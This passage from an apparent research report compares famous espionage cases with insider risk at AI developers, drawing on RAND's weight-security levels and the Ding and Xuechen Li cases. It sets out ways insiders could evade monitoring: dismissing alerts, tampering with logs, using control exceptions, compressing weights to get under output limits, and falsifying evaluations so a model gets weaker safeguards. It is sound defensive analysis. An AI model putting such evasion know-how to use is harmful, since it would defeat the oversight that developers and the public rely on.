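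In 2006, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, which studies insider threats of all kinds, compared spies with employees who had sabotaged their employers' computer systems. According to Herbig's summary, both groups often showed worrying behaviour beforehand, and many took technical steps that could have alerted their employers. Employers often missed or ignored their rule-breaking, and poor access controls helped both groups. These findings fit the Hanssen case closely, but they concern behaviour and employers' mistakes, so they don't show how many of the insiders were administrators of the systems they abused.

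### Other insiders with security duties

Kim Philby is the closest match to Ames and Hanssen. He was a senior officer in MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and spied for the Soviet Union for decades. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes how he rose to head MI6's anti-Soviet counterintelligence section and later served in Washington as its chief liaison with American intelligence. He could see what his own service suspected, what its allies believed and which sources mattered to them.

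Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, argues that Philby was dangerous because he worked close to where information is turned into judgments. Ames sought a similar position with the review group he proposed in 1989. Philby's case shows that a mole can get such a post and use it to follow doubts as they arise, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens because Graves chose him as the sharpest analogy for her argument.

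Other insiders had security duties that gave them much less power. Clayton Lonetree, the Marine guard whose confession Ames thought would distract investigators, gave the Soviets classified information from the Moscow embassy. He guarded the building and had no part in investigating spies. Herbig lists him as spying from January 1986 and under arrest by that December. According to Herbig and Wiskoff, the Marine Corps had been sending inexperienced guards to embassies in the Eastern Bloc, and it responded by sending only those who had already served at another embassy.

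Randy Jeffries had an even more minor security role. In 1985 he was a messenger at a Washington company that transcribed classified testimony for federal agencies and congressional committees. He had been there for two months and had no clearance, but part of his job was to tear up classified papers and put them in a dumpster. He took some home and offered them to the Soviet Military Office. The FBI noticed his visits and caught him within a week by having agents pose as Soviets. Jeffries needed no special authority or skill, because the company had been lying to government inspectors about its security procedures.

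Benjamin Bishop had a more senior position and better access. He was a retired army officer who worked as a contractor at US Pacific Command in Hawaii, as a planner and cyber defence specialist. In 2011 he began a relationship with a Chinese graduate student, and later gave her classified information on subjects including nuclear war plans and missile defence. His clearance required him to report contacts with foreigners, and he disguised this one by writing a masculine version of her name on the form. A court sentenced him to 87 months in prison in 2014. Anyone with a clearance could have disguised a contact in the same way, and nothing in Herbig's account suggests that Bishop's expertise in cyber defence helped him.

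Whether some insiders count as security staff depends on the definition. John Walker was a navy radioman who worked with the codes that protected the fleet's messages, and he betrayed them from 1968 until his arrest in 1985. Brian Orr was a civilian computer engineer who worked on the network that controls American military satellites. He lost his access in 2011, then retired and kept technical data that could have helped someone disrupt the system. He later sold it for $5,000 to an FBI agent posing as a Chinese representative. Neither man investigated anyone or granted access, but the security of a system depended on what each of them knew. This report counts an AI developer's infrastructure staff as security staff. If people like Walker and Orr also count, the share of insiders from the security function will be considerably larger than if the term covers only investigators and guards.

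Foreign services also value what spies outside the security function learn about it. Harold Nicholson was a CIA officer who trained new recruits and sold their names to Russia from 1994 until his arrest in 1996. From 2006 he used his son to contact the Russians from prison. They asked how he thought the Americans had caught him, hoping to find out whether someone in their own service had betrayed him. Nicholson told them the name of the CIA examiner whose polygraph test he had failed and described the agents who had interrogated him. His information was ten years old and came only from being investigated, yet the Russians paid $47,000. A serving investigator would presumably be worth much more to them.

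Guards are the simplest case, because they are often armed and stand next to whatever they are protecting. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threat* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), which Herbig summarises, draws lessons for managers of nuclear facilities from cases in many fields. One is the 1984 assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by Sikh bodyguards whom she particularly trusted and had insisted on keeping.

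Bunn and Sagan contrast diamond mines and casinos, which assume that their employees may steal and watch them accordingly, with intelligence agencies and nuclear organisations, which tend to see their employees as a carefully chosen elite. Managers who are proud of their staff's loyalty can come to believe that insiders are a problem only for other organisations. Security staff are probably the easiest to exempt from suspicion, since their job is to be suspicious of everyone else.

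Bunn and Sagan also warn managers not to assume that staff follow security rules, and give examples of guards at nuclear sites who slept at their desks or propped open doors. Careless guards are probably much more common than treacherous ones, and they make things easier for insiders in every other department. However, Bunn and Sagan chose their cases for the lessons they offer, so the cases provide little evidence of how often guards turn against the places they protect.

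### Length of spying

Of Herbig's 209 people, 54 never managed to pass any information. Another 38 spied for less than a year, 61 for between one and five years, and 56 for at least five. Ames, Hanssen and Montes belong to the last group, which makes up 36% of those who passed information.

None of these studies compares how long spies lasted in security posts with how long they lasted in other jobs. Taylor and Snow (1997) came close in *Cold War Spies*, which has an appendix listing each spy's occupation and length of spying for 139 cases from 1935 to 1996. But their article deals with motives and how the authorities caught the spies. Herbig and Wiskoff made the nearest comparison, between the agencies whose information the spies took or tried to take.

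| Owner of the information | Passed nothing | Under 1 year | 1 to 5 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military services | 37 | 18 | 22 | 16 |
| Intelligence agencies | 1 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| Defence contractors | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| FBI | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| State Department | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Among spies who passed something, 24% of those who took information from intelligence agencies lasted five years or more, compared with 29% of those who took it from the military services. The first group had only 21 people, so the difference means little. Two of the FBI's four spies lasted at least five years and two lasted less than one, but four people are too few to draw a conclusion from. Overall, there is no sign that working for an intelligence agency helped spies last longer once they had begun. The comparison of Montes with Ames and Hanssen pointed the same way. But most people at an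 intelligence agency are not in security posts, so these figures could easily hide an advantage for those who are.

The groups differ much more in how often the authorities stopped them before they could pass anything. This happened to 37 of the 93 military spies, but only one of the 22 who took information from intelligence agencies. Most of those stopped were young servicemen in the 1980s, and some were remarkably naive. Michael Tobias, a sailor who had stolen code cards, telephoned the US Secret Service and tried to sell them back. An experienced intelligence officer is unlikely to make that kind of mistake, and would probably know that the FBI watches embassies such as the Soviet one. It's hard to say whether this advantage comes from security work or just from being older and better informed.

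Herbig found that long spying careers had become less common. Among spies who began before 1980, 37% lasted at least five years, compared with 26% of those who began in the 1980s and 18% of those who began since 1990. She called the trend heartening, but people who began recently have had less time to spy for long, and the authorities may not have found the ones who are still spying.

The two PERSEREC reports show how much difference this can make. In 2002 Herbig and Wiskoff listed 65 spies who began in the 1980s, of whom nine (14%) had lasted five years or more. Herbig's 2017 report listed 74 for the same decade, of whom 19 (26%) had lasted that long. The number with shorter careers had hardly changed. The additions included Montes and Marta Velazquez, the fellow student who recruited her. They also included Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn, who together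 spied for Cuba for about thirty years before their arrest in 2009. Between the two reports, the group that began before 1980 grew by three, and so did the number in it who had lasted at least five years.

The 18% figure for the latest group will therefore probably rise. Spies who are unusually good at avoiding detection are counted late or never, and if security staff are better at this than other spies, they are the most likely to be missing from the count.

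### Limits of the record

The bias could also run the other way. A spy who copies documents may go unnoticed, but a counterintelligence officer who betrays human sources can cause a string of arrests, as Ames did, which the agency can recognize as a sign that something is wrong. So we can't assume that the true share of security staff is higher than the recorded one.

Government policy has also affected who appears in the record. Herbig and Wiskoff found that most of the spies the government prosecuted between 1950 and 1975 were in the armed forces or worked for them as civilians. The government was often reluctant to try spies in open court because a trial could reveal more secrets. When it prosecuted Kampiles in 1978, the government faced a Defense Department that did not want to admit the existence of the satellite described in the manual he stole. A 1980 law allowed judges to examine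 classified evidence in private and admit summaries of it. That law, a surveillance law and a greater willingness to prosecute helped triple the number of publicly known cases in the 1980s.

Some identified spies were never tried, and the files on others are still secret. Herbig and Wiskoff acknowledged that government records include more cases than they counted. Intelligence and counterintelligence officers seem especially likely to be missing from their count, because those trials would have exposed the most secrets.

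Fame distorts what people know about the cases that became public. Taylor and Snow noted that more information is usually available about famous spies, such as Walker, Ames and Jonathan Pollard, a navy analyst who spied for Israel. Herbig and Wiskoff named 14 people among the most "successful" spies, judging by how long they lasted and how much harm the public thought they had done. The list includes two of the FBI's four spies, Hanssen and Earl Pitts. Either the FBI's spies were unusually harmful or the public takes more notice when a spy-catcher turns out to be a spy, and the list can't show which. Most of the 14 came from outside the FBI, and a few had no clearance.

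The largest gap in the evidence is the number of loyal people in the same jobs. Herbig's figures on men and women show why this number matters. Men outnumber women among the 209 spies by 191 to 18, or more than ten to one, but she reports that four times as many men as women hold government and military jobs with access to secrets. Opportunity therefore accounts for part of the difference. Nobody can make the same adjustment for security staff without knowing how many of them there are. If they make up 5% of people with access and 5% of spies, they are no more likely to spy than others with access.

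Herbig and Wiskoff counted 35 Americans known to have spied or tried to in 1985, the peak year, when the Defense Department had about 4.3 million security clearances. That gives a crude rate for the whole cleared population of roughly one known spy per 120,000 clearances. The true rate was surely higher because some spies escaped notice, although a number of the 35 had no Defense Department clearance. Foreign intelligence services also concentrate on the people who know most, so this average understates the risk in sensitive posts. But even if security staff were ten times as likely as others to spy, the rate would be about one in 12,000, and an employer who suspected people just for holding the job would almost always be wrong.

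Another approach is to assess the job itself, which doesn't require a large number of spy cases. Herbig and Wiskoff complained that security officials preferred to assess people and rarely assessed jobs, and they cited a 1993 study by Crawford and Bosshardt as an exception. Crawford and Bosshardt asked intelligence specialists which features of a job with highly classified access made it most vulnerable to espionage. Based on their own judgment rather than a count of cases, the specialists ranked the sensitivity of the information first, followed by contact with foreigners, frequency of access and the threat from foreign intelligence at that location. Ames's job as a branch chief would have scored highly on all four, and Montes's on at least the first and third. The four features did not include power over investigations, logs or other people's access.

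## Which staff at an AI developer hold comparable access, and how close is the match?

The specialists Crawford and Bosshardt consulted judged a job mainly by the secrets it gives access to. Many jobs at AI developers give such access, because researchers and engineers need to work with the model weights. Security staff may rarely open the weights, but they control the records and the investigations. The closest match for Ames or Hanssen would be someone who can read the secrets and influence the search for whoever leaked them.

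*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out what protecting a frontier model would involve. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and describes five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The measures at each level are recommendations and don't describe any particular company, but somebody has to carry them out, so they give a good idea of which staff would hold what power.

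### Security engineers and investigators

At SL2, the security team tracks which people, devices and programs can reach which resources, and removes permissions that are no longer needed. From SL3, the lowest level meant to withstand a malicious employee, security personnel must review sensitive actions before staff can carry them out. The team also approves the software through which researchers use the weights, inspects samples of sensitive traffic by hand, sets decoys for intruders and runs a programme to detect insider threats.

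An engineer on such a team would know which actions raise an alert. Investigators who handle insider cases would know which colleagues were under suspicion and on what evidence. Hanssen had to search the FBI's case system to find out whether anyone was investigating him, but an investigator at an AI developer might learn this in the normal course of work, or guess it when colleagues stopped discussing a case.

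The team would also know where the controls don't apply. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its new security measures lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as one of its next steps. Any company with exceptions needs someone to keep track of them, and a list of exceptions would be very useful to a thief even though it contains no model weights.

At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related jobs. Most of them probably had no part in investigations, so the group is too broad to compare with a counterintelligence branch. A developer's investigators could also keep a case secret from engineers who work near them, as the CIA's mole-hunters seem largely to have kept theirs from Ames.

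In one respect, security engineers could have more power than Ames or Hanssen, neither of whom decided who got access to secrets. An engineer who manages permissions can give access to someone else, or to an account that nobody is watching.

### Infrastructure staff

Infrastructure staff manage the storage, the encryption keys and the clusters, which are the large groups of computers that train and run models. RAND considers writing code that can access the weights, or editing any code or settings that affect the system's security, just as sensitive as direct access to the weights. By that standard, an engineer who has never opened a weight file can have access as sensitive as that of a researcher who uses one every day.

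Infrastructure engineers also copy whole models as a normal part of their work, because a developer has to move the weights whenever it opens a new data centre or puts a model into service. RAND recommends that at SL3 no more than 20 people be able to make copies, and that several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy. Even so, a large transfer that would look alarming from anyone else could be part of an infrastructure engineer's job. Ames had a similar advantage when the CIA approved his lunches with a Soviet diplomat.

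Better technology could make these posts more sensitive. Almost all of RAND's experts favoured confidential computing, in which a protected part of a chip decrypts the weights, runs only code the developer has signed, and never releases the decrypted weights. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the study, supports the technique but told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that it has several weaknesses. One is that it does not protect a developer from the people who set up the system and have to sign the right code. Confidential computing would remove most researchers' direct access to the weights and so make these few people more attractive targets, much as strict need-to-know rules do in an intelligence agency.

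Developers rent space in the data centres of cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, so some of the people who run the computers work for those providers. A forum post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, argues that "insiders" in Anthropic's policy means the company's own employees and cannot plausibly include a cloud provider's staff. Whatever the policy means, a foreign intelligence service could recruit someone at either company, and the developer has much less say over whom the cloud provider hires.

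### Evaluation and safety staff

Evaluation staff know what the tests contain and see the results first. They often need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, to test what it can do without them. Safety staff build and adjust the model's filters and the monitors that look for misuse.

Their findings can determine what a developer releases to the public. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's assessment of its own models, tests before release led Anthropic to conclude that its model Mythos 5 was a significant advance in hacking ability. Anthropic made Mythos 5 available by invitation only. For general use it released Fable 5, which has identical weights but more classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

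Knowledge of safeguards can spread beyond the people who build them. When Anthropic published a 2026 risk report with some passages removed, it gave the full text to an internal team responsible for stress-testing it and to its technical employees more broadly. This lets more people notice mistakes, but a spy would not need a safety job to read the removed passages.

Outside contractors, like evaluators, have had access to models without safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that around 50,000 contractors, whose feedback Anthropic used, had this access between May 2025 and April 2026. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors' checks were too weak to stop even the less capable attackers it worries about.

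Evaluation staff therefore stand out more for their influence over what the company believes about its models than for what they can read, which makes them more like Montes than Hanssen. Policymakers relied on her account of Cuba because she was the expert, and executives rely on evaluators in much the same way when deciding on a release.

### Researchers and the broadest access

Other staff probably have more access than the security function to a developer's most valuable secret, its model weights. Nevo said in August 2024 that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies he thought took security most seriously. He named model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally. He accepted that, in some sense, these companies needed that many people to have access in order to do their work.

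RAND recommends much lower limits at SL3. No more than 100 people should be able to run any code they like on the weights through a system that restricts what comes out, and no more than 50 should be able to work with the weights directly, on an isolated network. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these numbers. Some thought a developer had to cut access to the low tens of people to secure its weights, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

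Nevo used a calculation to explain why the number of people with access matters. Suppose a chief executive is 98% sure that any given one of 50 employees won't steal the weights. If the employees act independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The chance is about 33% with 20 employees and 87% with 100.

The 2% is Nevo's guess at how sure anyone can be of a colleague, and it is much higher than the known rate of spying. At one in 12,000, which is ten times the crude American rate for 1985, the chance that a group of 50 includes a thief is about 0.4%. That figure is probably too low for weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars, since foreign services would concentrate on the people who hold them. Both calculations support reducing the number of people with access, but they imply very different levels of urgency.

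Companies have tightened access since 2024, though not completely. Anthropic's May 2025 report described a system in which employees must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval to gain temporary access to the weights. The same month, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a group working to make SL5 possible, said in the talk *Security* that developers' researchers still sometimes had weights on their own hardware and laptops.

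Researchers also know things that an infrastructure engineer may not. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers could protect the techniques and design knowledge that improve their models. This knowledge is in code, documents, conversations and the memories of researchers, executives and many other staff. It is also very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of improved algorithms.

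Researchers usually lack control over the record of what they did. Hanssen was in much the same position in the New York file room, before he held any counterintelligence post.

### The groups and the nearest parallels

The table shows what each kind of job could allow someone to do at a developer that does little to divide powers among its staff. Job titles vary between companies, and at a small developer one person may do several of these jobs.

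| Group | Can read | Can change | Could hide | Nearest parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineers | Permissions, logs, alerts | Who has access, and what raises an alert | Misuse, by treating an alert as a false alarm | Hanssen running the New York database, though he did not grant access |
| Insider-risk investigators | Open cases, suspects' names, evidence | Which leads the company follows | A lead that points to themselves or an accomplice | Hanssen reading the FBI's case files; Philby in MI6 |
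| Infrastructure staff | Clusters, storage and sometimes the weights | Storage settings, keys, the code around the weights | An extra copy among authorised ones | Ames's approved meetings; Walker's work with navy codes |
| Evaluation and safety staff | Test contents, results, models without safeguards | Tests, filters, monitor settings, written findings | A dangerous ability or a gap in a filter | Montes as an analyst; the review group Ames proposed |
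| Researchers | Weights, training methods | Models and training code | Little, unless they also control logs | Hanssen in the New York file room |

No row combines the access, judgement and cover that Ames had as branch chief. An AI developer could come close by giving one senior security manager access to the weights, the alerts and the investigations. Smaller companies may do this unintentionally because they have few people to share the work.

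Anthropic classifies insider risk by access to the systems that process model weights. It calls the risk from someone who has, or can request, that access "sophisticated insider risk", and the risk from other employees "basic". Since May 2025, when it introduced the ASL-3 Security Standard, its policy has left sophisticated insiders outside that standard's scope. The distinction works for theft but much less well for concealment. An investigator who could see every open case but could not get access to the systems that process weights would count as a basic insider, although he could do a great deal to protect a thief.

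### Warnings and weakened safeguards

Hanssen told the KGB about the investigation into Felix Bloch, and an investigator at an AI developer could similarly warn an outsider, such as a foreign service or a former colleague. A few words would be enough for the outsider to destroy evidence or stop contacting a source, and the tip-off would be hard to prove afterwards.

Governments may increase the number of people who could give such a warning. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, recommends that developers tell regulators about the risks of the models they use internally. Developers would submit signs of insider threats mainly in confidence and leave them out of public summaries. Regulators could then notice if a company was ignoring a problem, but their own staff would hold sensitive information about the company's investigations.

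Weakening a safeguard takes different access. In the contractors' case, a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the filters against biological weapons and the logs, and this took eleven months to fix. Nothing in The Next Web's account suggests that anyone did it deliberately. But someone who understood such a setting could use it to remove a protection along with the record of its removal and, if caught, say it was a mistake. Hanssen was believed when he told a far less plausible story about the colour printer.

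### False evaluation results

A falsified evaluation could do harm even if nothing were stolen, because test results help determine which safeguards a model gets. *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, Anthropic's May 2025 announcement, says a model that reaches certain levels of ability must have stronger filters against misuse and stronger security for its weights. Anthropic had decided that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these protections. It gave them to Claude Opus 4 before it was sure they were necessary, and said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

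If an insider made a dangerous model look harmless at that point, the company could release it with weaker filters and store its weights less securely, making them easier for someone else to steal. His colleagues would lower both protections in good faith, so he would not have to touch them himself. He might not need to invent any numbers either, since a test that is too easy or poorly run can miss an ability, and an honest evaluator could make the same mistake.

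An insider working for a rival might also exaggerate a danger to delay a release, or discredit the evaluation team so that managers ignored its next warning. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists sabotage and manipulation of models, alongside theft, as things the company's security work should prevent. A false evaluation result could lead a company to a bad decision without any change to the model.

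This should be easier to recover from than what Ames did, which led the Soviet authorities to execute CIA sources. A developer that doubts a result can have another team rerun the test on the same weights, and if an insider has leaked the questions, it can write new ones.

But someone has to doubt the result first. If the same team repeats the test, it may only repeat the error, and meanwhile people may already have used the model to do harm. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw them. Falsifying a result is therefore most dangerous when the company bases an irreversible decision on one team's work.

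### One copy or two decades of secrets

Stealing a model's weights could take only one successful copy. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The thief would also escape the developer's monitoring and could train away the model's refusals. Copying the weights of Fable 5 would also give the thief Mythos 5, because the filters that distinguish the two are not in the weights.

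Hanssen's value to the Russians, by contrast, came from many deliveries over more than two decades. An intelligence service that already had a developer's best weights might have less reason to keep its insider there, so the insider might never spend years cautiously taking the small, repeated risks that eventually exposed Ames. Monitoring that detects a theft within hours is therefore much more important than an inquiry that succeeds after several years.

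The contrast is less sharp than it first appears. Ames did much of his worst damage with a single delivery in June 1985. Weights also go out of date as developers train better models. Nevo told Rodriguez that stealing them could still give a country years of advantage, and that a model capable of something terrible stays capable of it after its developer has moved on. But a country competing to build the best models would have good reason to keep an insider in place to steal the next model and the algorithmic knowledge that comes with it.

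### Large files and small secrets

A source's name fits on a slip of paper, but the weights of a frontier model take up a terabyte or more, so a developer can slow theft by limiting output, a defence that the CIA did not have. RAND suggests that researchers could run any code on the weights if the system limited the total output, for example to one gigabyte per person per month. At that rate, one researcher would need about 83 years to take a one-terabyte model.

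The real margin is smaller because a thief might not need the full file. A model often works reasonably well with each weight stored in 4 bits instead of 16, and a quarter of some models might be enough to give him dangerous abilities. Together, these savings would reduce the terabyte to about 63 gigabytes, which one person could take in just over five years and 50 people in about five weeks. RAND therefore recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are when setting a limit. By May 2025 Anthropic had introduced what it called preliminary limits on outgoing data, which it expected would eventually make it very difficult to take the weights unnoticed.

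These limits work best against researchers and outside hackers. They are less reliable against staff who administer them or move whole models as part of their job, so the size of the weights protects a developer least from some of the people in its security function.

Many other secrets at a developer are as short as a name. A 256-bit encryption key, the length RAND recommends, takes 64 characters to write down, although a thief would still need the encrypted file. The name of a suspect, the location of a decoy or the threshold for an alert is even shorter. Thiergart said an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code. Unlike a set of weights, any of these is short enough for Montes to have memorised.

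### Clearances and logs

AI companies generally do not put their staff through government security clearances. Thiergart thought that the American process was too slow for the industry, and that the strict division of information usual in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much. This difference from intelligence agencies may matter less than it seems, since background checks caught neither Montes nor Hanssen.

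Developers should have a larger advantage in record-keeping. The FBI's records were too poor to show who had known about Motorin and Martynov. RAND expects a developer to log which account accessed the weights and when, even at SL1. At SL2, it also expects the developer to store logs of sensitive activity where nobody can edit them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it collected its security logs centrally, analysed them automatically and raised alerts about unusual activity. Such alerts would probably have picked up Hanssen's searches.

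As rud.is pointed out, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its offline monitoring, which reviews activity after the event, did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Many of the people with the most valuable access work on those clusters.

An administrator with enough privileges might also be able to interfere with the logging system at developers below SL4, the level at which RAND first calls for hardware protection of the monitoring logs. Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most frontier developers were somewhere around finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Nothing in the official account suggests that Hanssen altered the FBI's logs. He relied on nobody reading them, which a mole who received the alerts himself would not need to do.

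## What insider cases have AI developers had, and what do their security standards cover?

Court papers describe in some detail two engineers accused of taking AI secrets, Linwei Ding at Google and Xuechen Li at xAI, Elon Musk's company that builds the Grok models. Both employers had logs of the copying. Google's logs had contained the evidence against Ding for a year and a half before anyone looked at them. A jury convicted Ding, but most public information about Li comes from xAI, which sued him.

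Neither man is known to have worked for a foreign intelligence service, and neither had a job in security, investigations or evaluation, though Ding worked on infrastructure. The files at issue were mainly documents and code, but the security standards that apply most directly to AI developers are about model weights.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use for AI, run efficiently in Google's supercomputing data centres. The job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that managed it and the models it supported. He was infrastructure staff in a broad sense, but there is no sign in the indictment that he managed permissions, encryption keys or logs.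 He resembles Brian Orr, the engineer who sold what he knew about a satellite network, more than someone who could have interfered with Google's checks on its staff.

In May 2022 Ding began copying text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop. He converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, a method that prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 500 files. The evidence at his trial covered more than two thousand pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. It included the design of Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Limiting outgoing data to a gigabyte a month, as RAND suggests, slows the theft of model weights but probably would not have stopped Ding, because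 two thousand pages should fit easily within that limit.

In June 2022, soon after the uploads began, the head of a young Chinese technology company called Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent five months in China that winter and joined fundraising meetings for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for training large models. He pitched it to investors in Beijing that November and did not tell Google about either company.

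While Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern scanned his badge at his Google building to make it look as if he was at work. Ding had no authority over Google's security records, but lending out his badge let him put false entries in one of them. Google's systems compared the locations of badge scans and logins, and were meant to alert its security team to mismatches. A login from China on a day when the intern scanned his badge might have exposed him, although Google also restricted network access for employees who travelled there.

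Google did notice one theft itself. On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, this time to a second personal account, and within a week a Google investigator had questioned him. He said that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and that he had no intention of leaving. He then signed a statement that he had deleted all non-public Google information he held, without mentioning the earlier uploads. Google seems to have accepted this, much as the FBI accepted Hanssen's story about the colour printer.

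Six days later Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. He had downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, after signing the statement. On 29 December, The Wire China reported, Google's security officials received a tip about his activities in Beijing. They locked his laptop, searched his network activity history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the first of them nineteen months old. The FBI likewise did not read its audit logs until someone made an allegation.

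Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 and later expanded the case to seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all fourteen. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he did so because no rational jury could have been sure that Ding knew or intended, during the period of the thefts, that the Chinese government would benefit.

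Chhabria gave two descriptions of the theft that are hard to reconcile, though he was deciding a different question each time. In August, when deciding whether Ding had worked for a government, he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September, when deciding how long Ding should spend in prison, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". He gave Ding a day less than twelve months because he thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reported.

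Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Ding was therefore an insider, but on the present evidence not a mole. The Justice Department called the January verdict the "first-ever conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges", but a ruling seven months later threw out that conviction. Anyone counting spies at AI companies would have included Ding in July and probably left him out in September, although his conduct was the same. The ruling concerned what prosecutors could prove about his knowledge, and left open whether China's government would have gained from the files.

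### Xuechen Li at xAI

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first twenty or so engineers. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he helped develop and train Grok and was responsible for components across all of the company's technology. Such breadth is expected at a new company with few staff, and it probably gave him wider access than Ding had at Google.

xAI says that on 25 July 2025 Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage that he controlled. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On his last day, 1 August, he signed the certificate in which departing staff confirm that they have searched for all company documents and returned them. So Google and xAI each obtained a signed assurance from an engineer who, on their account, still had the files. Such a document may help a company in court, but it gives little protection against someone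 who is already willing to steal.

xAI discovered the copying on 11 August during a routine review of its security software logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. This was seventeen days after the copying and ten days after Li had left. xAI found it far sooner than Google found Ding's first uploads, and without anyone making an allegation first, but too late to stop the files from leaving.

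xAI also alleges that Li renamed and compressed the files and deleted his browser history and system logs. If so, he had apparently not managed to delete the logs that exposed him. An engineer on xAI's security team might have been able to reach those logs, or might have done the routine review himself and reported nothing.

All this comes from xAI, the plaintiff, which had an interest in making both the theft and the secrets sound as serious as possible. The strongest support for its account is a confession that xAI says Li made with his lawyer present, in a handwritten note and again in meetings on 14 and 15 August. On 2 September a federal court granted a temporary restraining order against Li. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that his lawyer had conceded that the court would issue an order, but worried that parts of it could force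 Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case.

xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that employees who left for jobs there had taken source code and other secrets with them. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case for good, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Her ruling was about OpenAI's conduct and did not clear Li of copying the files.

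A check on Li's finances would have been little help to an investigator. According to xAI, he had received about $7 million for his shares by the day he copied the files. Ames's spending stood out because it was about four times his take-home pay. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay by one of the people behind the IAPS proposal on risk reporting, cites reports that OpenAI let staff sell shares in October 2025 and that 600 people sold $6.6 billion worth, an average of $11 million each. Payments like those the KGB made to Ames would not stand out among colleagues that rich. Wealth may also make staff harder to bribe, but Li was already wealthy when, according to xAI, he took the files.

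### Careless insiders and missing cases

Careless staff are insiders too, and Anthropic had several security lapses in the spring of 2026. In March a wrongly configured publishing system revealed information about its model Mythos Preview earlier than intended, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that in April an outside contractor's access reportedly allowed an unauthorised group to use Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release.

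The setting that turned off both filters and logs for Anthropic's contractors weakened oversight more than any of these lapses did. So the publicly known cases include insiders damaging a developer's safeguards, but apparently by accident.

The two deliberate cases are weak evidence of how often security engineers, investigators or evaluators betray their employers. Both men were leaving for other jobs, and Ding had also presented his own company at an investor conference, which Google could have heard about. A mole has no reason to do either, since he is worth more to a foreign service the longer he stays.

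There has also been little time to catch a mole. About 36% of the spies in Herbig's count who passed information lasted at least five years. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made the value of language models widely obvious, in November 2022, less than four years ago. If someone began spying on a developer that month, and spies at AI companies last about as long as those in Herbig's count, the chance that he is still undiscovered is more than one in three. The real chance is probably higher, because Herbig could not count undiscovered spies.

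A company that did find a dishonest investigator might also dismiss the person quietly to avoid embarrassment, just as the American government once avoided espionage trials to protect its secrets. Google reported nothing publicly when it first caught Ding copying files, so far as the indictment shows, and the case became public because the FBI took it up.

### RAND's security levels and recruited staff

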